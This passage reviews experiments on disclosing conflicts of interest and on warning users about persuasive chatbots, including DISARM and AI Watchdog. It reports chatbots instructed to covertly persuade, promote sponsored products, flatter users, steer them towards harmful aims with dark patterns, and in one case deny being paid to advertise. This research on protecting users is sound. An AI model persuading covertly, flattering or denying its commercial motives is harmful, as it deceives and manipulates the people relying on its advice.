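One flaw in the experiment is that advisers and estimators both undervalued the jars when there was no conflict, so inflated advice tended to push estimates towards the truth. Discounting that advice could therefore make an estimate worse. With disclosure, the average estimate of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but individual errors were larger because the estimates were so scattered. Some people presumably discounted the advice heavily and others hardly at all.

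Cain and his colleagues addressed this by using house prices, which the 261 participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out any disclosure by hand. Actual prices averaged about $190,000. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed a conflict $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but the effects on earnings were similar to those in the coin experiment.

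A chatbot may not feel guilt that disclosure could relieve, but the people who write its instructions might. A company could also make its chatbot push harder if warnings started to reduce sales, much as advisers did when they expected people to discount their advice. An experiment that adds a warning but keeps the chatbot's instructions fixed cannot detect either effect.

### Following advice that people distrust

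Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) studied this in *The Burden of Disclosure* with a choice between two lotteries. In the first experiment, 240 members of the public took part at a research truck in Pittsburgh, half as advisers and half as choosers. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pretest preferred it. Some advisers received their own lottery roll only if the chooser picked Lottery B. Choosers saw all the prizes and decided in front of the adviser.

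When advisers had no conflict of interest, 93% of choosers picked lottery A, the better one. When advisers had a conflict and didn't disclose it, 42% of choosers picked lottery B, the worse one. When advisers had to write that it was in their interest for the chooser to pick B, 76% picked B.

Choosers still rated A's prizes as more attractive, so they had not come to believe that B was better. Among those whose advisers recommended B, disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale, which on its own would suggest that disclosure worked, but it also raised discomfort about refusing from 2.57 to 3.14. Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a request from a beggar, because refusing feels unkind once both people know what the adviser stands to gain.

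Five further experiments varied the conditions.

| Change to the experiment | Share choosing the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| Larger prizes | 30% with no disclosure, 75% with disclosure |
| Note from the experimenters instead of the adviser | 53%, against 75% when the adviser disclosed |
| Whether the adviser knew about the note | 60% if the adviser knew, 43% if not, 77% when the adviser disclosed |
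| Decision made after the adviser had left | 12% with no disclosure, 42% with disclosure |
| Chance to reconsider in private after disclosure | 71% at first, 41% afterwards |
| A mystery prize that only the adviser knew about | 55% with no disclosure, 82% with disclosure |

Pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party, when the adviser didn't know about it, and when choosers could decide alone. But people who decided in private were still more than three times as likely to choose the worse lottery if their adviser had disclosed the conflict. Even the best arrangement, in which the adviser didn't know about the disclosure, seems only to have undone the harm disclosure caused. In that case 43% chose the worse lottery, almost the same as the 42% who did so without any disclosure in the first experiment.

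These results support only part of the coin-jar account. Advisers who disclosed were not significantly more likely to recommend the worse lottery, although it is harder to exaggerate when recommending A or B than when giving a dollar figure. The first experiment showed some sign of moral licensing. Advisers who had won a roll could choose either lottery for themselves, and 62% of those who had disclosed took the better one, compared with 33% of those who had not.

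*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people also worry about appearing to accuse the adviser of bias. They worried whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict was large or small, but they worried less when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser.

Maya has no adviser watching her, and she may feel little obligation to a chatbot or the company behind it. Experiments with "sponsored" labels in chatbots are a closer test of her situation. If she does feel some pressure, it would be better for her to learn about the commission from her phone or browser than from a friendly message from the chatbot.

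### When disclosure does help

Disclosure sometimes does reduce bias in advice. Sah and colleagues point to experiments where this happened, either because sanctions were available or because the same pair dealt with each other repeatedly, so reputation mattered. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy again used coin jars, this time in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but may also be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

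Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging results apply widely. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. But professional bias is often unintentional, and clients may never find out about it. Disclosure might therefore work better for a chatbot that follows a written instruction to sell a fund, which is closer to deliberate lying, than for a well-meaning doctor or a chatbot that has picked up a slant in training.

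How much thought people give to a disclosure also matters. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more and find the post more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. Someone who skims a note about a commission might similarly conclude that the chatbot knows a lot about the fund.

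All of these recipients had to work out how far to discount the advice. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people came closer to discounting biased advice enough when they saw it directly alongside unbiased advice. For Maya, that would mean seeing the chatbot's recommendation next to one from an adviser who earns nothing from her choice.

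## Does it help to be told at the outset what a chatbot is trying to do?

When human advisers disclosed their conflicts of interest, the people they advised sometimes ended up worse off. Similar disclosures about chatbots have had mixed results. Telling users that they are talking to an AI system does little or nothing to change how much it persuades them. In a large experiment, researchers also told users what the chatbot had been instructed to make them believe, and its persuasive effect fell by half. "Sponsored" labels and general warnings about bias have had much less effect, although some of these findings are less conclusive than they first appear.

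### Knowing that it is an AI

The simplest of these tools is a notice telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested disclosure on written arguments. In the study, 1,601 Americans rated a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after reading a case for it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

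The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase differed by only 0.11 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). People who thought a human expert had written the argument moved about one point further than people who saw the AI label, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Many readers learned from the label that an AI had written the argument, but they were just as persuaded as readers who saw no label. Without the label, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the argument, while 39% thought a human had. With it, nearly everyone thought an AI had. Readers probably saw no reason to think less of an argument because an AI wrote it, especially when the label described the AI as an expert.

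AI labels can matter more on pictures than on arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. One conjecture that fits both results is that if a photograph of an event is AI-generated, the event may never have happened, whereas a label doesn't change whether an argument is sound.

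The evidence from conversations is less consistent. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories even when they thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that such chatbots succeed despite seeming to be AI. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the 554 participants in the 2026 study gave up more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought they were talking to a person. An AI label might therefore reduce a chatbot's influence over users who would otherwise mistake it for a human. It would probably not have that effect on Maya, who has never thought that a person writes her money-advice app's replies.

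### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared identity disclosure and intent disclosure in one experiment. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated one of 60 policies, chatted with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The survey introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence without telling them that persuasion was its goal.

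One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first spent at least ten seconds on a card that had the EU's "AI generated" badge and said they would be talking to a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and gave the position the chatbot would argue for. It also described the chatbot's method, said the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose, and quoted from its instructions.

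| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Remembered the disclosure | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label told people almost nothing new. In fact, 29.5% of the people who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

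A statistically nonsignificant result may only mean that the experiment was too small, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided that a change of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They were able to rule out both a reduction and an increase of that size. After adjusting for people's opening opinions and the policy under discussion, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label might still have reduced persuasion by a point or two.

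The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). About a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure could not correctly recall it. If it had no effect on them, it reduced the shift among the rest by about 8.6 points. Everyone gave their first rating before seeing a card, so the disclosure could not have produced this result by changing their opening opinions.

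The participants' other answers roughly fit Friestad and Wright's model of persuasion knowledge. On seven-point scales, people who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 higher for awareness of the persuasion attempt than people who saw only the AI label, and 0.49 higher for counterarguing, which included looking for flaws in what the chatbot wrote. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0), so they did not resist by cutting the conversation short. They were hardly any angrier, which suggests they were thinking of objections more than resenting the pressure. This matches Wood and Quinn's conclusion from the older forewarning experiments.

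But participants described their counterarguing only after giving their final rating, and some may have inferred it from not having changed their minds. The disclosure card also combined the chatbot's aim, method and secrecy, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. People who received no disclosure already averaged about 4.6 out of 7 for awareness of the persuasion attempt, so many had guessed what the chatbot was doing. Those who saw the card may have been affected more by learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose than by learning the purpose itself.

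The equivalent card for Maya would include the company's instruction to promote the fund without mentioning the commission. A company would have an obvious reason not to show her this. In the experiment, the intent disclosure also lowered people's opinion of the campaign. They rated its methods 0.34 points out of 7 less acceptable and were 0.35 points more inclined to penalise it, for instance by withholding support or holding it publicly accountable. The AI label had neither effect.

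These results have other limits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and they tested one model with one set of instructions. The disclosure appeared to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies, but this is less impressive than it sounds because their method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average. It is more convincing that the reduction was similar in the more and less persuadable halves of the list. The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen, so it could not compensate by arguing harder. People had to chat for at least two rounds, and they saw the card only once. The disclosure was also true, whereas a company that wrote its own card might leave out the part about the commission.

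An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate. The disclosure therefore halved the effect of information that was one-sided but mostly accurate. The experiment included no impartial chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people would still have believed one.

### Sponsored recommendations

Chatbots have begun to show ads. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google began showing ads in AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. The usual disclosure is a small "Sponsored" label.

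*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how such labels affect what people choose. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US picked a book that they expected to receive. One in five books were randomly designated as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot that either listed those books first or actively recommended them. In the version with disclosure, participants read in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each sponsored book.

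| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuaded, no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuaded, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
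| Chatbot that persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, a difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.47 after correction for multiple comparisons). Unlike Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's equivalence test, this result does not rule out a useful effect. Salvi and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Before that correction, their standard errors imply a plausible range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part in separate rounds of the study, about two weeks apart. Even a fall of 12 points would have removed only about 30% of the chatbot's effect, since 61.2% is 41 points above what chance would produce.

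Participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. Their detection score was the proportion of those books that were really sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Someone could therefore read every "Sponsored" label, consider the chatbot's advice fair, and score zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, but they did not test this explanation.

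The transcripts suggest another possible reason. The chatbots praised sponsored books, but they also attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged the alternatives more, and this predicted their choices better than praise did. The models chose these tactics during the conversations, so the association may not be causal. If it is, the labels were in the wrong place, because a "Sponsored" label beside a recommended book doesn't alert readers to the faint praise for the book below it. Sometimes the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, just as readers in the earlier blogging experiment took a disclosure as evidence of expertise.

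People may also have had little reason to resist. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and a sponsored title was on average no worse than any other. When the experimenters later offered $1 in place of the book, most people took the dollar. In the older experiments, warnings had almost no effect when the topic had few personal consequences. The choice of a free novel also has few, but Maya has more to lose than these participants did.

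After people chose between the book and the dollar, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. Most people who had kept their book still did so, but the share keeping it fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that had talked to a persuading chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels all along. Salvi and colleagues infer that people learned more from the debriefing than from the labels. That seems reasonable, though the debriefing also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have led some people to give up a book they would otherwise have kept.

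### What people did with a "Sponsored" link

In a smaller experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested such a label in the middle of a chat, using a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. The 179 participants used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some saw no adverts, some saw unlabelled adverts, and some saw adverts with a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. The link opened a window that listed the products and explained why the user had seen them.

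About half of the people given the link didn't notice it, and only four clicked it. Most participants who saw adverts noticed brand names, but many did not recognise them as advertising. One took the product links as a sign that the chatbot was using credible sources. With GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than the one without adverts. The disclosure lowered their trust.

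Tang and colleagues had only about 30 people in each group and did not observe any purchases, so they could not tell whether the link made the adverts less effective. Their chat records show that about 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop, far more than clicked on the link. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Users apparently expect to learn about advertising by asking the chatbot, but that same chatbot is doing the advertising. If Maya asked hers whether it earned a commission, its instructions would lead it to avoid the question.

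### Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them

Some chatbots influence people by agreeing with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this flattery, known as sycophancy, with 2,610 people who had a recent or past dispute with someone they knew. Participants discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that such conversations make people less willing to repair a relationship.

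A banner above the chat throughout carried no warning, a plain AI label, a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the same warning with a statement that this behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The plain label had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

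The results show a smaller contrast between perceptions and influence than the title suggests. The two warnings reduced people's certainty that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For certainty about being right, the confidence intervals reached 0.19 and 0.20, so the data did not rule out an improvement of that size. By the same test, the harsher warning was ineffective for willingness to make amends. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

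If the warnings did fail, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it could be because flattery works by making people feel understood, and the warnings left that feeling unchanged. They also suggest that people can easily assume a general warning applies to everyone else, or that it makes them wrongly feel they understand the system. They tested none of these explanations. The wording may have mattered too, because participants read that the chatbot "may" agree with them when they were wrong, although it had instructions to take their side.

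Small changes in the wording of a warning can affect whether people follow an AI's advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people AI recommendations in a medical task and told them how often the system was wrong. People followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions when the researchers emphasised the risk of error than when they emphasised its accuracy. But users can respond to such a warning by checking the recommendation when the task has right and wrong answers, while someone who has just heard from a chatbot that she treated her sister fairly has no similar way to check.

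### Warnings about biased autocomplete

An AI system can also influence people without making an argument. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty, some of them using an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. The opinions of those who used the tool moved towards its position, and most of them did not realise that it was biased or that it had influenced them. Warning them before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

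The suggestions influenced people more when they appeared as autocomplete than when the same material appeared as ordinary text on the page. This implies that writing with the suggestions influences people beyond the effect of reading them. But opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggested text, so the effect can't depend entirely on people putting the tool's words into their own essays.

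In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible account of what happens. They asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good or bad for society, using autocomplete that favoured one answer. Immediately afterwards, they played each person a recording of their session and asked what they had been thinking. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for a second or two, often before they had decided what to write next. One participant recalled, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

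Once they had a suggestion, people asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than coming up with their own point. One participant had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything.

This kind of checking offers little protection against one-sided material. Each suggestion about fake news or harassment may be true, and the bias comes from what the tool leaves out. Someone who has read a warning about bias would still judge the suggestions one at a time, and could accept them all. One participant who noticed the slant still accepted a few suggestions, and said this was to explore how the tool worked.

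Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People were more likely to write about a topic when the tool made suggestions about it, even after accounting for suggested text they had accepted directly. Part of this association must run from the writing to the suggestions, because autocomplete responds to what the person has already started writing. The interviews and session records make it easier to understand why warnings failed in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, but they do not establish the reason, because neither included a test of a warning.

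### Why one disclosure worked better than the others

| Experiment | What people learned | What they were doing | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the argument | Reading | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | Their partner was an AI | Discussing a policy | None detected, and probably under about 2 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, intent disclosure | The chatbot's aim, method and orders to hide its purpose | Discussing a policy | Halved |
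| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the chatbot was promoting | Choosing a book | Small reduction, possibly chance |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot might wrongly agree with them | Discussing their own dispute | Small reduction at most, possibly chance |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing tool was biased | Writing | None detected |

The most natural explanation is that specific disclosures work and vague ones do not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment supports this directly because it varied only the disclosure. But the "Sponsored" labels were specific too, since they marked the exact books the chatbot was promoting. The intent disclosure also told people how the chatbot would try to persuade them and that it meant to hide this from them.

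Even accurate knowledge of an influence can also be too general to act on. In the virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupils, and in 26% when it did not. Those figures include conversations before and after participants learned about the sensing. One participant said afterwards, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, and a person who knew about the sensors would have no reason to watch for that.

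The tasks may matter as much as the wording. A person discussing a policy can start thinking of objections as soon as a card reveals the chatbot's position, but a reader choosing a novel has no claim to dispute. Someone using autocomplete is busy composing sentences, and in the older experiments a distracting task seemed to stop warnings from working. These differences between tasks would explain the pattern in the table, but this is a conjecture, because the experiments also differed in their warnings, stakes and measures of influence.

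*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports the same pattern in another experiment, in which 2,144 Americans argued with a chatbot about economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the opposing party, which made the chatbot less persuasive. But the chatbot had been instructed to be truthful and defend the view of most economists, so the warning mainly helped people hold on to a misconception.

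A more direct test would show Salvi and colleagues' book buyers a card like the one that worked in the policy experiment, quoting the chatbot's instructions to promote certain books. If they still chose those books as often, the task or the low stakes would be a likelier explanation than the label's wording. The same test with savings accounts instead of novels would be closer to Maya's decision, in which she chooses between products while a chatbot makes arguments about something she cares about.

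## Do warnings during the conversation reduce its influence?

Most of the disclosures described so far stayed the same whatever the chatbot wrote, but two prototypes from 2026, DISARM and AI Watchdog, respond to individual replies. In an experiment with DISARM, people's beliefs moved far less towards the position that a manipulative chatbot was promoting. In an experiment with AI Watchdog, people followed fewer of a chatbot's slanted suggestions, although the groups were too small to show which of the tool's four versions worked best. Neither experiment included an honest chatbot, so it is unclear whether the warnings would also turn people against good advice.

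### What a DISARM user sees

Suppose Maya's money-advice app had DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues built. The chatbot's first three replies would look ordinary. After she had time to read the third, a notice in the middle of her screen would warn her that the chatbot could be manipulative and name the kind of pressure in that reply. Tags would also appear under any earlier replies that contained a pressure tactic, showing her that the pressure had begun while the conversation still seemed normal. After a short tutorial, DISARM would not interrupt her again.

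The tags sort 17 tactics, such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. Every reply has a "Scan" button. If Maya scanned the reply about people her age, she would see the highlighted phrase with a sentence on how the tactic might be influencing her. DISARM would also pick out the other replies that used social pressure and dim the rest.

A conversation summary, laid out like a nutrition label, gives the share of replies that used a manipulative tactic, lists the tactics and hidden aims, and describes what a healthier version of the assistant would have done. It shrinks to a button in the corner, which grows and wiggles when another manipulative reply arrives. The full summary reappears when the conversation ends.

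Several of these features came out of the 12 interviews. Interviewees had found the panel beside the conversation overwhelming, so Smith and colleagues removed it and based the summary on a simpler end-of-conversation report. The first notice had sometimes appeared before people finished reading the reply it referred to, so the researchers delayed it. Some interviewees wanted earlier or more urgent warnings, but most preferred to carry on without repeated interruptions, so DISARM has only one compulsory notice. The researchers also made the chatbot less blatant. The interviewees were all volunteers aged 22 to 35, recruited through the researchers' own networks, who had a degree or were studying for one, so other users might have asked for something different.

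### How far beliefs moved

In the main experiment, 488 people in the US rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were in each rating. The statements included "Overworking can lead to better outcomes" and "Companies generally act in users' best interests". Each person then picked one of the two to four topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and discussed it with a chatbot for seven to ten messages. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim without revealing that it had one. Smith and colleagues give the example of nudging someone who asks about managing money towards high-risk decisions, which is very close to Maya's case. About half the participants had DISARM, and the rest had an ordinary chat window.

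| Average | Ordinary chat | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before, out of 100 | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Belief after | 52.8 | 38.8 |
| Belief shift | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| Increase in confidence, out of 100 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trusted the chatbot's intentions, out of 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Considered the advice biased, out of 7 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Planned to act on some of the advice, out of 7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

After adjusting for topic, DISARM reduced belief shift by 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This is a large effect, with no sign that it was confined to a few topics. The result also eases two worries about applying the older forewarning experiments to chatbots, because DISARM users were discussing something they were relatively unsure about and had read three of the chatbot's replies before they saw any warning. Without a rating taken just before the warning, we can't tell whether users recovered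 from the influence of those replies or weren't moved much by them in the first place.

Individual results varied widely. If the shifts followed a bell curve, about one in six DISARM users still moved at least 25 points towards the chatbot's position, as Maya did, compared with about one in three people without DISARM.

Some of the change in both groups' ratings may have come from offering people the statements they had rated lowest, since unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same statements again. The experiment can't show how much of the change this explains because no group chatted about a neutral topic, but it shouldn't affect the 12-point difference between the groups.

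Users' confidence in their views rose by about 11 points in both groups, even though DISARM users rated the chatbot lower on every measure of trust, including how capable it was. DISARM users were also less inclined to follow its advice, but this effect (0.52 standard deviations) was smaller than the effect on trust in its intentions (0.84). Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that a warning changes what people think of a chatbot more than what they plan to do. The gap is suggestive, but they did not test it, and all of these answers came from a questionnaire that did not require anyone to act on the advice.

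### Reasons the effect could be smaller in practice

Before each reply, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and DISARM displayed that choice as tags. A tool monitoring another company's chatbot would not have access to this information. Smith and colleagues tried a detector that worked from the text alone but abandoned it as unreliable, so their result shows what effect tags can have when they are nearly always right.

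The chatbot was also instructed to back off when a user resisted and to stop using any tactic after three attempts. If a tag prompted a user to object, the chatbot would then have put less pressure on them, which may account for part of the smaller belief shift. A company that depended on the chatbot for sales would have reason to give it the opposite instructions.

Another possible explanation is a demand effect, in which participants guess what the experimenters want and respond accordingly. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is manipulating them can guess that they aren't supposed to be persuaded, and may adjust their second rating to match. This is hard to rule out here, but it can't fully explain how people respond to warnings. The people Ibrahim and colleagues warned about flattery could have made the same guess, yet their views of their own disputes barely changed.

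It is also unclear which part of DISARM helped. It gave users a general warning, tags, explanations, a statement of the chatbot's hidden aims and a running summary. The statement of aims is a form of intent disclosure, which halved persuasion on its own in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policy experiment. A tool with only the tags might not have the same effect as DISARM.

A smaller shift also wasn't always better. Most people would want to be protected from the idea that companies generally look after their users, but another of the eight statements, that AI can help with decision making, is reasonable to believe.

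### What DISARM users wrote back

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from DISARM users by how they responded to the chatbot. Some messages fell into more than one category.

| Response | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
| Arguing with the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
| Redirecting the chatbot | 24.0% | "what are the other ways?" |
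| Expressing doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | "I am not sure I believe you" |
| Confronting its motives | 4.6% | "I need objective advice, not flattery" |

DISARM users were probably less passive than the 40.5% suggests. The average conversation had about eight user messages, and the notice came only after the chatbot's third reply, so people wrote perhaps a third of their messages before seeing a warning. Without a matching count for the ordinary chat, we can't tell how much resistance DISARM added.

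People disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives. That may have been sensible, because those who argued with its claims tended to shift slightly less towards its position (r = −0.13), while challenging its motives had no reliable link with the direction of the shift. Users who offered less resistance tended to shift further towards it (r = 0.28). These correlations don't show that arguing protects people, since someone who is hard to persuade is also more likely to argue. But they fit the older finding that warnings work mainly by making people think of counterarguments. Maya may learn something useful if she asks for the fund's fees, whereas the chatbot can simply deny an accusation that it is manipulating her.

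DISARM did not suggest replies. Smith and colleagues propose that later versions could help users ask for evidence, request other options or tell the chatbot to drop a line of argument. They also worry about creating a "protective honeypot", an interface that reassures people it is safe to go on talking to a system they ought to leave. Their experiment could not detect this problem, because participants had to send at least seven messages. When real savings are at risk, the best response to the first notice might be to close the app. An experiment would need to let participants do that and count how many did.

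### A dog that barks at slanted replies

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings affect what people choose. In its interface, an animated dog beside the chat window barks when software detects a dark pattern during the conversation. The user then sees a message with the name of the suspected pattern and a question about the reply, and is left to decide whether anything is wrong.

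The 150 participants, 30 in each of five groups, planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then researched a presentation on social media. The experimenters instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern at ten set points. It might flatter the user, favour one brand, claim a human memory such as the smell of bread, introduce a topic nobody had raised, or encourage something unhealthy or careless. After each of these replies, participants made a choice, and the experimenters counted how often they followed the chatbot's suggestion. Participants could also flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern.

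One group had no help from the dog. Two groups had prebunking, a briefing on the five patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups instead saw just-in-time warnings when the software detected a pattern. One of these groups could dismiss each warning, while the other had to type a response before continuing, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

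| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Share of steered replies flagged | p-value for following the steer, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% | – |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% | 0.073 |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.004 |
| Warning that required a response | 63.0% | 0.7% | 0.147 |

The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect at the usual 0.05 threshold, reducing compliance by 18 percentage points. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the warning requiring a response would work best.

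The clearest example was a choice between two real hotels. The chatbot wrote warmly about the one with the lower Google rating and higher price, and described the other in one plain sentence. Half the people with no help (about 15) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% (about 4) of those who saw the dismissable warning. Participants could check the ratings and prices through links to Google, which may be part of why the warning helped.

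Most of the other choices are harder to interpret. After a compliment, for instance, the chatbot made one suggestion, and anyone who accepted it counted as complying. But a suggestion for a day in Paris can be good even if it follows flattery. No group used an unslanted chatbot, so some of the 71.7% must be people accepting ideas they would have liked anyway. The tasks also included choices after ordinary replies, which could have shown whether the dog put people off ordinary suggestions too, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report compliance only for the slanted ones.

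The hotel choices were hypothetical, so participants may have compared their options less carefully than they would for a real trip. On the last choice in each task, 18% of answers were missing, and the experimenters counted these as resistance. If people whom the dog kept interrupting were more likely to give up, some of their apparent resistance was fatigue.

### Why one significant result doesn't make a winner

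Each p-value in the table compares one version with the group that had no help, so the table doesn't show whether the dismissable warning works better than the other three versions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared the two kinds of warning directly, and the 9-point difference between them could easily have been chance (p = 0.194).

The experiment doesn't clearly show which warning works better. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the dismissable warning reduced compliance by somewhere between 8 and 28 points, and the warning that required a response reduced it by between 0 and 18. The dismissable warning could be as much as 20 points better or 1 point worse, so the results favor it but are compatible with no difference. An experiment would need more than 70 people in each group, instead of 30, to have a good chance of detecting a real difference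 of 9 points.

Both briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points and narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The effect would probably have passed it if the 60 people who had a briefing had been analyzed as one group. That comparison was not planned, so it is weak evidence. But the difference between a 12-point and an 18-point reduction is well within the range of chance, so it would be odd to call one a failure and the other a success. Compliance was lower in all four groups that had help. Warning people in some way probably reduced compliance, but the results can't be used to rank the types of warning.

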